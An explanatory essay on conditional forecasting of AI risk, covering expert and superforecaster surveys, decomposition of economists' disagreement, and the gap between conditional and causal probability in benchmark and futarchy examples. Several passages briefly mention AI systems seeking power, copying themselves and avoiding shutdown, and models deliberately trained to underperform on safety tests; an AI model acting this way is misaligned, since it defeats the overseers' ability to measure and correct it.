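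All these numbers come from the forecaster's own beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks chess scores reveal the risk of an epidemic will rate them as very informative.

### Asking experts for the questions

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better forecasting questions, whereas most research on forecasting has looked for accurate forecasters and taken the questions as given. For its study *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), the institute conducted interviews between May 2022 and October 2023 with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The four conditional pairs on Metaculus about human extinction use questions from this study.

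In interviews lasting about an hour, each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. The interviewer then asked which events with at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, would raise that probability most. The person chose one event and gave a new probability of extinction if it happened. The interviewer repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, to trace one path of increasingly strong warning signs. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how one event changes the probability of the next and of the final outcome.

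The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions, but interviewees still tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events over more likely but duller ones. The researchers suspected that their technique had encouraged this.

A team that included the interviewers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, sometimes changing their meaning. One expert suggested that an extinction-level virus might become physically possible and available to small groups. Observers can settle the finished question, but it is about experts' opinions. It asks whether, by 2030, at least 60 percent of a panel of experts think that making such a pathogen is or will be possible within 70 years, and at least 30 percent think it could be done for under $5 million.

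Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and one with a similar record, then spent about a minute on each question. Five colleagues who were very familiar with the views of worried experts ranked the questions on those experts' behalf. The researchers kept 11 of the interview questions, later added two more, and asked the eight forecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts each answered three or six randomly selected questions, so only four to six experts rated each question.

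The superforecasters initially gave extinction an average probability of 0.25 percent, and the experts gave it 16.8 percent. The table shows the average value of information for some milestones, as a percentage of each respondent's maximum.

| Milestone and deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not reduce the risk (2050) | 6.34 | not asked |
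| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power (2050) | 1.59 | 3.00 |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap (2030) | 1.37 | 0.18 |
| Spending on computing power is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention (2070) | 0.54 | 10.19 |
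| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned (2070) | 0.37 | 14.71 |
| Machines match human intelligence (2040) | 0.14 | 4.19 |

("Aligned" means, roughly, that a system reliably pursues what its developers intend.)

Superforecasters got little information from milestones that describe only what AI can do, and more from milestones that involve visible harm. They gave about even odds (53 percent) that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but assuming this happened did not, on average, change their estimate of extinction risk. Experts gave it a similar chance, 60 percent, but assuming it happened raised their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of 1.4.

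The absence of aligned AI was the most informative milestone for the experts, raising their estimates by half, but it lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built any highly capable AI, aligned or not. Forecasters who agree on the wording of a condition can still disagree about what else would be true if it were met.

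### How much weight can the rankings bear?

The question about AI shutting people out ranks near the top of the superforecasters' list because of one respondent. This person gave the event a 0.5 percent chance, but thought it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. Multiplying 0.005 by 0.10 gives 0.0005, so half of the extinction risk this person saw was in futures where the event happens. The respondent's value of information for the question was therefore 25 percent of the maximum. The other respondents thought the event much more likely, at 18 percent on average, but it barely changed their estimates of extinction risk. Without the outlier, the question's average value of information would fall from 3.55 percent of the maximum to about 0.5 percent, below the averages for four other questions with a 2030 deadline.

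The top score, for a million deaths, also depends on one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an outlier in a group of eight may represent a real faction among forecasters generally. That is reasonable, but it means the ranking of the questions could easily change with a different eight people. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

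There is stronger evidence that the interview questions are more informative than existing ones. The researchers took ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, another forecasting site, and had the same superforecasters rate them. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every popular one. Questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00 percent.

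This result holds without the outlier, the question about shutting people out. The other six interview questions for 2030 still average 0.8 percent, against roughly 0.1 percent for the popular ones. But the researchers had selected most of the interview questions for their apparent value, partly from quick ratings by the same superforecasters, while they chose the platform questions for their popularity. They also included two interview questions that they drew at random from the lower-rated half. With superforecasters, these scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent, and their average of 0.14 percent is close to the platform questions' 0.12. Much of the advantage may therefore come from selecting the best questions from a long list. But the selection worked badly for the experts. For 2030 questions, the rankings by the five stand-ins correlated negatively with the experts' own ratings, and one of the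 two randomly drawn questions, on AI systems that buy goods by themselves, came second.

Scores for separate milestones can't be added up, because two milestones may provide much of the same information. The researchers therefore asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four high-ranking milestones happening or not: the million deaths, the shutting-out of people, the feasible pathogens and the power-seeking AI. Seven replied. If all four happened, the group's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its baseline, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times. The average baseline had risen from 0.25 percent in the main survey to 0.94 percent, mainly because one respondent went from 1 to 4.2 percent. Events in the intervening months or the exercise itself may have caused the change.

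### A warning sign or a cause?

The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI shut many people out by 2030 than if it didn't. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, found this surprising. A frightening incident could show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it could also reduce the risk by scaring governments and companies into acting. The experts' answers combine the two effects. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict the trees to causal links, and their interviewers did not explore which links the experts thought were causal.

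In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed choosing milestones by their causes and effects instead. Experts draw a map with arrows from each capability to the others it would help produce. Milestones with many outgoing arrows are candidates for "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of gas, because progress on one would signal that several others may follow. A canary need not have a high value of information. If everyone expects it next year, they will learn little if it arrives on time, but a lot if it doesn't.

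### What would change each side's mind

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 in which the institute also brought the two camps together. The eleven participants who were worried about AI were all specialists, and the eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. They read, argued online, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and would do most to change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

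The two groups barely converged. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and many participants said the arguments were not what had moved them. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement.

The two groups mostly differed on which questions mattered most. Worried participants wanted to know about alignment and whether research on it was succeeding. Sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and about AI systems seizing power in harmful ways. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI capabilities, though often discussed, were weak cruxes for both groups.

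One of the best questions shared by the sceptics and the worried group was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, while its absence would reassure the worried group, because AI would then have advanced for years without these abilities appearing.

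A question can inform both sides without bringing them closer. Say a sceptic starts at 0.1 percent and a worried colleague at 20 percent, and METR's finding would move them to 0.3 and 25 percent. The sceptic's estimate has tripled, but the gap between them has grown from 19.9 to 24.7 points. For this reason the institute also calculates a "value of discrimination", which is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer:

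VOD = disagreement now − [P(A) × disagreement if A + P(not A) × disagreement if not A]

The two people usually assign different probabilities to A, so the formula uses a compromise between those probabilities. It measures disagreement with the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as before, adding up what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right.

One of the top cruxes was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points between a typical pair. The institute points out that this is partly inevitable, because if a single question could settle such a large disagreement, it would probably be smaller already. The institute also had no estimate of how the cruxes were related, so nobody knows how much closer several of them together would bring the groups.

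Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90 percent chance, and the median worried participant 88 percent. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. When asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, they were much closer, with medians of 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

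### How fast, or with what effect?

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of disagreement in economic forecasts with a larger survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned five groups: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. About 3 percent of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it, so the answers may not represent the wider professions. They reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to reduce this problem.

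Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Software work | Other abilities | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Writes literature reviews like a good doctoral student; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Laboratory systems make rapid advances in solar cells; taxis drive themselves anywhere a person could | 47.4% |
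| Rapid | AI outperforms all freelance software engineers | Compresses years of research into months or days; robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

The descriptions cover only capability, so an ability counted if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people, even if regulation or habit prevented its use. Respondents then forecast economic outcomes in each scenario and overall.

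The economists' median forecast for annual economic growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Their baseline was 2.5 percent. Weighting the three medians by the scenarios' average probabilities also gives 2.5 percent, so the group's answers are consistent. The next table shows the medians for 2050, with the two groups of AI professionals combined. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62 percent in early 2026.

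| | Growth: baseline | Growth: rapid scenario | Participation: baseline | Participation: rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

All the groups expected faster AI progress to go with higher growth and fewer people in work. But even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth below the roughly 4 percent that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. In their written explanations, the economists mentioned slow adoption most often. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity figures. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

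Karger and colleagues estimate that in the rapid scenario AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050. The economists' median forecast for labor force participation is 59.2 percent in the slow scenario and 55.0 percent in the rapid one, a difference of 4.2 points, or about 11 million people in the current adult population. They caution in a footnote that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, so the difference between the scenarios is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

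### Separating the sources of disagreement

Two forecasters may expect different growth because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how it would affect growth. Karger and colleagues separate these two sources of disagreement using variance decomposition, which they illustrate with two invented forecasters.

| | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Baseline |
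|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster 2 | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.76% |

Both are also unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points if it isn't.

We can simulate growth rates by choosing one of the two forecasters at random, then drawing a scenario using that person's probabilities, and then drawing a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario. Over many repetitions, the growth rates have a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 6.05. We can then ask how much of that variance comes from each of the three steps.

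The first step is to average the two growth forecasts in each scenario. Forecaster 1 gives rapid progress four times the probability that Forecaster 2 does, so their growth forecasts for that scenario get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 percent. Without rapid progress, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the average is 2.24 percent, which is 5.36 percentage points lower.

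Disagreement about pace depends on this distance. The average probability of rapid progress is 0.25, and each forecaster's probability differs from it by 0.15, so this disagreement contributes 0.15² × 5.36², or 0.65.

Disagreement about effects is what remains when both forecasters assume the same scenario. In rapid futures it is 0.8 × 0.2 × (8 − 6)² = 0.64, and in the others it is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.4 − 2)² = 0.04. Weighting these by 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.19, so the two forecasters disagree mainly about pace.

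The rest of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, not from disagreement among forecasters. Uncertainty about which scenario will happen contributes 4.74, and uncertainty about growth within each scenario contributes 0.47.

The economists' real answers look very different:

| Source of variance | Invented forecasters | Economists: growth to 2030 | Economists: participation in 2050 |
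|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about pace | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78.4% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |

Economists disagree roughly fifty times as much about how AI will affect growth to 2030 as about how fast AI will progress. They also disagree more about effects than pace when forecasting unemployment, household income and the concentration of wealth. Most of the variance, though, comes from individual economists' uncertainty about what would happen in a given scenario.

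The first and third rows of the table also add up to a kind of value of information, the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone learned whether AI progress will be rapid. For growth to 2030 that share is only about 5 percent, so by the economists' own estimates, learning the most important fact about AI capabilities in 2030 would reduce their uncertainty about growth only slightly.

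Economists disagree about the pace of AI progress. The middle half of their probabilities runs from 17 to 60 percent for the slow scenario and from 7 to 20 percent for the rapid one. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts. The published figures imply that their average expected growth is only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, so an economist who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance would have a baseline forecast only about 0.13 points above that of one who gives it 7 percent. The same disagreement would affect forecasts a great deal in a group that expected rapid progress to bring growth of 20 or 30 percent.

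This may help explain why Tom Cunningham concluded the opposite in 2025. He compared published forecasts of AI and growth, and argued that people disagree mainly about the future of AI and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues accept that their survey may have missed people with the most extreme expectations. They also showed respondents historical growth figures prominently, which may have kept the forecasts close to those figures.

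A second survey gives some support to this result. In February 2026, the institute's regular panel of AI experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than respondents to the first survey had, but the two groups' economic forecasts were much the same.

### Incoherent answers and bundled scenarios

Karger and colleagues checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100 percent and that the baseline was consistent with the forecasts for the three scenarios. They contacted people whose answers failed and let them revise. If someone didn't revise, the researchers removed the forecasts that failed certain checks and kept the others. The revisions made little difference to the group results.

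The decomposition requires a stricter kind of coherence, because the spreads of a person's forecasts must also be consistent with each other. Respondents gave a range of outcomes for the baseline and for the rapid scenario, and the researchers used these to calculate the range for the other two scenarios. Sometimes no range for those two scenarios is consistent with the respondent's answers. Suppose an economist's baseline growth forecast has a standard deviation of 1 point, and so a variance of 1. The economist gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points if it happens. The rapid scenario then contributes 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the baseline variance, which is more than the total of 1, so the other scenarios would need a negative variance.

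Between 11 and 21 percent of the economists' forecasts failed in this way, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them from the decomposition. Superforecasters' forecasts tended to fail less often and the public's more often. Some failures may come from the bell-shaped and similar curves that the researchers fitted to people's answers. But forecasts that give rapid progress a high probability are more likely to fail, so excluding the failed forecasts could make disagreement about pace look smaller than it is.

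The decomposition also combines the slow and moderate scenarios. If two economists disagree about which of those is more likely, the method counts the resulting difference in growth as disagreement about effects, although they disagree about pace. This can't matter much for growth to 2030, because the medians for the two scenarios are 2.0 and 2.6 percent. Moving 43 percentage points of probability (the interquartile range of answers) from moderate to slow would lower expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

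A harder problem is that each scenario combines many abilities. Research, programming, creative work and robotics may not advance at the same speed, and respondents had to decide which scenario fitted best overall. One economist who assumes the rapid scenario may picture excellent software but clumsy robots, while another pictures both working well. If they then give different employment forecasts, the decomposition counts the difference as a disagreement about economics, when it is actually about what AI can do. Even people who read the description the same way may differ about how far beyond the threshold progress would go.

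Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. The respondents' written explanations are some evidence for that, but the survey has no numbers to test it. Setting separate conditions for software and robots would provide those numbers, but with three levels of progress for each, respondents would face nine combinations instead of three scenarios, and the survey already took a working day.

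## Does a conditional probability show that one milestone causes another?

A high conditional probability doesn't show that one milestone causes another. A storm is more likely when a barometer falls, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. Similarly, a forecaster can think a laboratory trial is much more likely to succeed if a model passes a virology test, without believing that passing the test would cause the trial to succeed.

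Answering the causal question requires the intervention probability, P(B | do(A)). This is the probability of the target B if someone brought about the condition A from outside, changing nothing else except what follows from A. The conditional probability P(B | A) covers futures in which A happens for the usual reasons, and those futures differ from futures without A in many other ways too.

### What can lie behind the number

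The most obvious explanation for a high P(B|A) is that A helps cause B. For example, METR asks whether AI progress speeds up once AI matches top researchers. It could, because such systems could do the research themselves.

B can also influence A. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) describes a hypothetical climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. If emissions rise, the climate gets worse and frightened voters demand the treaty, so emissions are more likely to have risen in futures with the treaty. With AI, a successful laboratory trial could persuade companies to train their next models on laboratory records, and one of those models could then pass the virology test. The trial can come first even if the question sets a deadline of 2027 for the test and 2028 for the trial. The question writer can prevent this by counting only trials that begin after a model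 has passed the test.

A common cause is something that makes both milestones more likely. The most likely candidate is general capability, because more computing power and better training methods improve AI at many tasks together. Knowing which event came first doesn't rule out a common cause. In another of Dynomight's examples, a billionaire who hates a company's chief executive buys the company, fires the executive and then ruins the business out of spite. The share price falls after the firing, even if the executive was terrible and firing them helped.

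The date of A can also be evidence about the pace of progress. Suppose everyone agrees that some model will eventually pass the virology test. If progress is fast, a model passes in 2026 and the trial has a 60 percent chance of succeeding by 2028. If progress is slow, a model passes in 2030 and the trial has a 10 percent chance of succeeding by 2028. With even odds of fast and slow progress, the baseline is 35 percent. Forecasters already expected a model to pass, so a pass in 2026 raises the forecast to 60 percent only because the early date shows that progress is fast.

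In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate of yearly epidemic risk rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent on the condition that AI matched a top team of virologists in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the experts didn't expect that until after 2030, so they had to imagine AI being years ahead of their expectations, probably in other fields as well as virology. Some of the increase may reflect that wider progress, and the published medians don't show how much.

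### A link with no cause behind it

Suppose that AI's general capability at the end of 2027 will be either high or low, with equal odds. If it is high, a model passes the virology mark (A) with probability 0.9 and the later trial succeeds (B) with probability 0.6. If it is low, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Passing the test has no effect on the trial, so a forecaster who already knew the level of capability would learn nothing more about the trial from the test result. A hundred equally probable futures look like this:

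| General capability | A and B | A, not B | B, not A | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 27 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| Low | 1 | 9 | 4 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 28 | 27 | 7 | 38 | 100 |

A model passes in 55 futures, and the trial succeeds in 28 of them, so P(B|A) is 0.51. No model passes in the other 45, and the trial succeeds in 7 of those, so P(B|not A) is 0.16. The trial is more than three times as likely to succeed if a model passes as if none does, even though whether a model passes has no effect on the trial.

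Now suppose that somebody makes a model pass in all hundred futures without changing its general capability. The trial still succeeds in 30 of the high-capability futures and 5 of the others, so P(B | do(A)) is 0.35, the same as the baseline. The two calculations use the same success rates with different weights:

P(B|A) = P(high|A) × 0.6 + P(low|A) × 0.1 = 0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.51

P(B | do(A)) = P(high) × 0.6 + P(low) × 0.1 = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

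A pass that happens for the usual reasons raises the probability of high capability from 50 to 82 percent, but a pass that somebody has arranged leaves it at 50 percent.

Developers can make a model pass by training it for the test. In the extreme case, a company includes the test's questions and answers in the training data. The score rises, but a forecaster who knows why should keep the probability at 0.35.

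Outsiders usually don't know why a score rose. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that some company has trained for the test so thoroughly that a pass is guaranteed at either level of capability. A pass is then less informative, and P(B|A) falls from 0.51 to 0.44. A failure is as informative as before, with P(B|not A) still at 0.16, because it can occur only if no company trained this way.

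### Can a score cause anything?

The skill behind a benchmark score could well cause uplift, but the score itself is only a measurement and doesn't cause it. For example, a model that recognises why cells in a culture are dying can tell a novice what to change.

For this reason P(B | do(A)) has no definite value until someone specifies how the score goes up.

| How a company raises the score | What changes | What should happen to the uplift forecast |
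|---|---|---|
| Trains on the test's own questions and answers | The score alone | Nothing |
| Allows ten attempts per question instead of one | The conditions of the test | Nothing |
| Trains on records of failed experiments and their remedies | Troubleshooting skill | It rises if novices fail for lack of such advice |
| Trains a larger model on more data of every kind | General capability | It rises for many reasons, troubleshooting being one |
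| Removes the safeguards that made the model refuse | Willingness to answer | It rises if people in the trial get the same version |

A company that trains its model for a test often teaches it some of the skill along with the answers, so real cases will usually fall between the top row and the third.

Scores can have effects of their own because people act on them. A high score might lead a foundation to fund a laboratory trial, which would make a successful trial more likely. It might also lead the company to add safeguards, which would reduce the help ordinary users get. Either could happen even if the model had obtained its score by memorising the answers.

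### Is a correlation enough for early warning?

A conditional probability is enough for early warning, whatever connects the two milestones. In the example above, a regulator who sees a model pass should raise the forecast from 0.35 to 0.51 and prepare accordingly. This holds as long as the regulator doesn't try to change the score and the correlation hasn't changed since the forecaster estimated it. But a regulator who wants to reduce uplift by keeping virology out of the training data needs to know about causes.

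Training for the test can break the correlation, and companies are more tempted to do it once a score has consequences. If a high score triggers expensive safety rules, a company may train its model to answer badly, and a low score would then no longer be reassuring.

New kinds of model can also break the connection between test scores and usefulness, which forecasters will have learned from general-purpose chatbots. A specialised model trained on virology papers might pass the test and still be poor at coaching a beginner who can't describe what went wrong. Laboratory robots could greatly increase what novices achieve while test scores stay the same.

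Safeguards matter because the test and the trial may use different versions of a model. In the trial that Parry and colleagues describe, some models had their biosecurity safeguards removed. A company's public model could fail the virology test by refusing to answer, while novices in such a trial do well with the unrestricted version.

Selective reporting makes a pass less informative even if nobody trains for the test. In the example, a model passes with probability 0.2 when capability is low. If a company tests five versions and publishes only the best result, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, assuming the results are independent once capability is fixed. When capability is high, a pass is almost certain. A published pass then raises the forecast for the trial from 0.35 to only 0.40, rather than to 0.51. Readers can correct for this if they know how many versions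 the company tested, but companies don't always publish that number.

### The dispute over conditional markets

The difference between P(B|A) and P(B | do(A)) has caused a long argument about betting. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed that organisations use conditional markets to advise their decisions. Traders might bet on what a company's share price would be if it fired its chief executive and, separately, on what it would be if it didn't. Each bet is called off if its condition fails. The company could then choose the option with the higher price. Hanson calls the idea futarchy when governments use it.

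Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, objected that such prices can favour one option even when everyone knows the choice makes no difference. In the example, Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush are running for president, and traders bet on whether North Korea will attack the United States with nuclear weapons. There are seven equally likely states of the world. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them. Each candidate wins two of those four, and an attack follows in one of each candidate's two. In the other three states, a rival overthrows Kim and there is no attack. Clinton wins one of these and Bush wins two.

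Clinton therefore wins in three states and Bush in four, with one attack under each. The conditional probability of an attack is 1/3 given a Clinton win and 1/4 given a Bush win, so voters who followed the market would elect Bush. But by assumption, changing the winner in any state doesn't change whether an attack occurs, so the intervention probability is 2/7 for both candidates. Kim's survival is the common cause, because it makes an attack possible and a Clinton victory more likely.

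One reader pointed out that if voters learn Kim's fate before the election, traders could take it into account. Anders_H replied that the problem arises for someone who bets before the news about Kim comes out, because that news will affect both the election and the chance of an attack.

Dynomight found a similar ambiguity in a real market, which put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4 percent if it did not. A no-fly zone could cause a launch by leading to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. It could also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and likely to take other risks.

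### Two coins

Dynomight later sharpened the argument with an example about two coins, which Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* sets out in full. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that lands the same way every time, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. Traders can buy tickets on either coin, and each ticket pays $1 if its coin lands heads. A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

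Anyone who had to choose a coin at the start should choose A. But suppose a trader buys a ticket on coin B for 90 cents before the revelation. If B always lands heads, the ticket's price will rise, the organiser will flip B and the trader will gain 10 cents. If B always lands tails, the price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. The trader can't lose money on the ticket at any price below $1. P(heads | B is flipped) is practically 1, while P(heads | do(flip B)) is 0.59.

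Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this as a real market with play money. According to the site's newsletter post *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed coin B to 90 percent. Another user tried to close the gap between the coins by setting up more markets, but failed.

After the revelation, prices were right. The final choice was also good, because an organiser who waits for the news and then flips the better coin gets heads with probability 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 0.84. The earlier prices, however, were a misleading guide to which coin to flip without further information.

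Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the misleading prices could last until the close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the market closes at once, and on a 2, the organiser reveals the nature of coin B. Each is equally likely to come first. If U is the price at which a ticket on B breaks even before the revelation, then

0.5 × (0.59 − U) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

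The first term covers an early close, after which the organiser flips B without anyone knowing which kind it is. The second covers a revelation that B always lands heads. A revelation that it always lands tails adds nothing because of the refund. The solution is about 74 cents, well above the 60 cents for coin A, so on an early close the organiser would flip B, even though it is one percentage point less likely to land heads. The mistake would be bigger if coin B had only a 45 percent chance of always landing heads. Its break-even price would then be 62 cents, and the organiser would still flip it instead of the 60 percent coin.

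Hanson agrees that prices in both versions would be far too high. He replies that the bias arises only when traders set the price, then information arrives, and then somebody uses it to decide. An organisation can avoid this sequence by announcing exactly when it will decide and using prices from just before then. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can run a new market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. In the daily lottery, traders would then choose among coin A, coin B and waiting for more news.

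### When the decision maker knows more

The same order of events arises if the decision-maker already has information that traders lack. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes a board that knows exactly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders have only a rough idea. Traders would then learn something about the company from a firing, so prices can favor keeping the executive even when firing would be the better choice given what the traders already know. Hanson deliberately chose a bad case and says that the problem is rare across the range of correlations he tried. His evidence is a set of geometrical examples, and he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

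The release of an AI model could easily be such a case. Suppose 20 percent of new models are dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one has a 10 percent chance of leading to a disaster, compared with 1 percent for a safe one. A company's private tests catch 90 percent of the dangerous models, and it doesn't release those. The chance of disaster given a release is then about 1.2 percent. If the company had to release a model regardless of its tests, the chance would be 2.8 percent. An outside forecaster who answers 1.2 percent is correct, but the answer would mislead a regulator who is considering weakening the tests.

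Hanson's remedy is to let people with inside information trade, so that prices already include what they know. Abaluck's proposal to give automated forecasters access to laboratories' internal data would work similarly. An earlier reply by Hanson, *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, adds that traders know far more about causes than a simple statistical model includes, and that prices should reflect that knowledge. That is true, but even a trader who understands the causes perfectly will pay 90 cents for coin B if the bets are called off in the right cases.

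*Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* (2026) argues that the bias survives even if prices alone determine the decision. In its example, a market decides whether to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly reduce national welfare. Traders may believe that the market will approve the bull only when the economy is strong. Anyone with private evidence of a strong economy will then bid up the "approve" contracts, so approval will tend to coincide with a strong economy and the belief will sustain itself. A trader who prices only the bull's effects loses money. In Hanson's terms, the information that arrives after the price comes from other traders' bids, so an organisation can't collect it all beforehand. The argument shows that this could happen but doesn't establish how often it would.

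Some suggestive evidence comes from Ford, where employees traded on whether customers would like proposed car features if the company tested them. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that traders were much too optimistic about features with low and middling prices. The 2026 critique suggests that traders expected Ford to test a feature only if managers had reason to think well of it. But Ford may have refunded some bets on untested features instead of settling them at zero, so the figures are hard to interpret.

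A market whose forecasts guide a decision also gives traders a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but gives solar only 1/3. If the expert honestly corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because nobody can check the correction. The expert does better by correcting the solar forecast and also claiming that wind has no chance of profit. The company then invests in solar, the trade on wind is refunded, so the expert loses nothing on the false claim, and the expert collects an expected reward of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

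Together, Anders_H, Dynomight and Bailey have established that called-off bets measure P(B|A), that this can differ from P(B | do(A)) even if every trader understands the causes, and that real traders bid accordingly. Hanson has established that the difference disappears when no relevant information comes between the price and the decision. The Manifold newsletter takes a middle position. It accepts the coin result but notes that the example depends on precisely known odds and a revelation scheduled before the market closes. It also reports that traders used conditional markets to play rock-paper-scissors against one user and won 4–3. However, random play would have given them an even chance of winning the best-of-seven contest.

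Most forecasts that link one AI milestone to another don't meet Hanson's condition. Nobody decides at a fixed moment that a model will pass a virology test by the end of 2027. A forecaster gives the conditional probability in 2026, a year of AI news follows, and the progress behind that news also determines whether a model passes. Insider trading and clear decision times can help with a question about releasing a model, but not much with this one.

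### Forecasting an experiment

A more direct approach is to ask forecasters about an experiment that removes common causes. A randomised controlled trial assigns access to AI at random, so the two groups work at the same time, in the same laboratories and, on average, with the same abilities. A forecast of the difference between the groups is therefore a forecast of a causal effect. When Parry and colleagues asked for such a forecast, the median forecasts implied that AI would raise the share of novices completing the core tasks by 15 percentage points, but the trial found no significant difference.

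That trial randomised access to AI, but a question about a benchmark needs a comparison between models. A forecaster could be asked, "If researchers randomly assign 150 novices either to a model that scored above 60 percent on the virology test or to the same company's previous model, which scored below 40, what share of each group will complete the core tasks within eight weeks?" The answer would show whether the newer model is more helpful, but not whether virology skill is the reason, since the newer model is probably better at everything.

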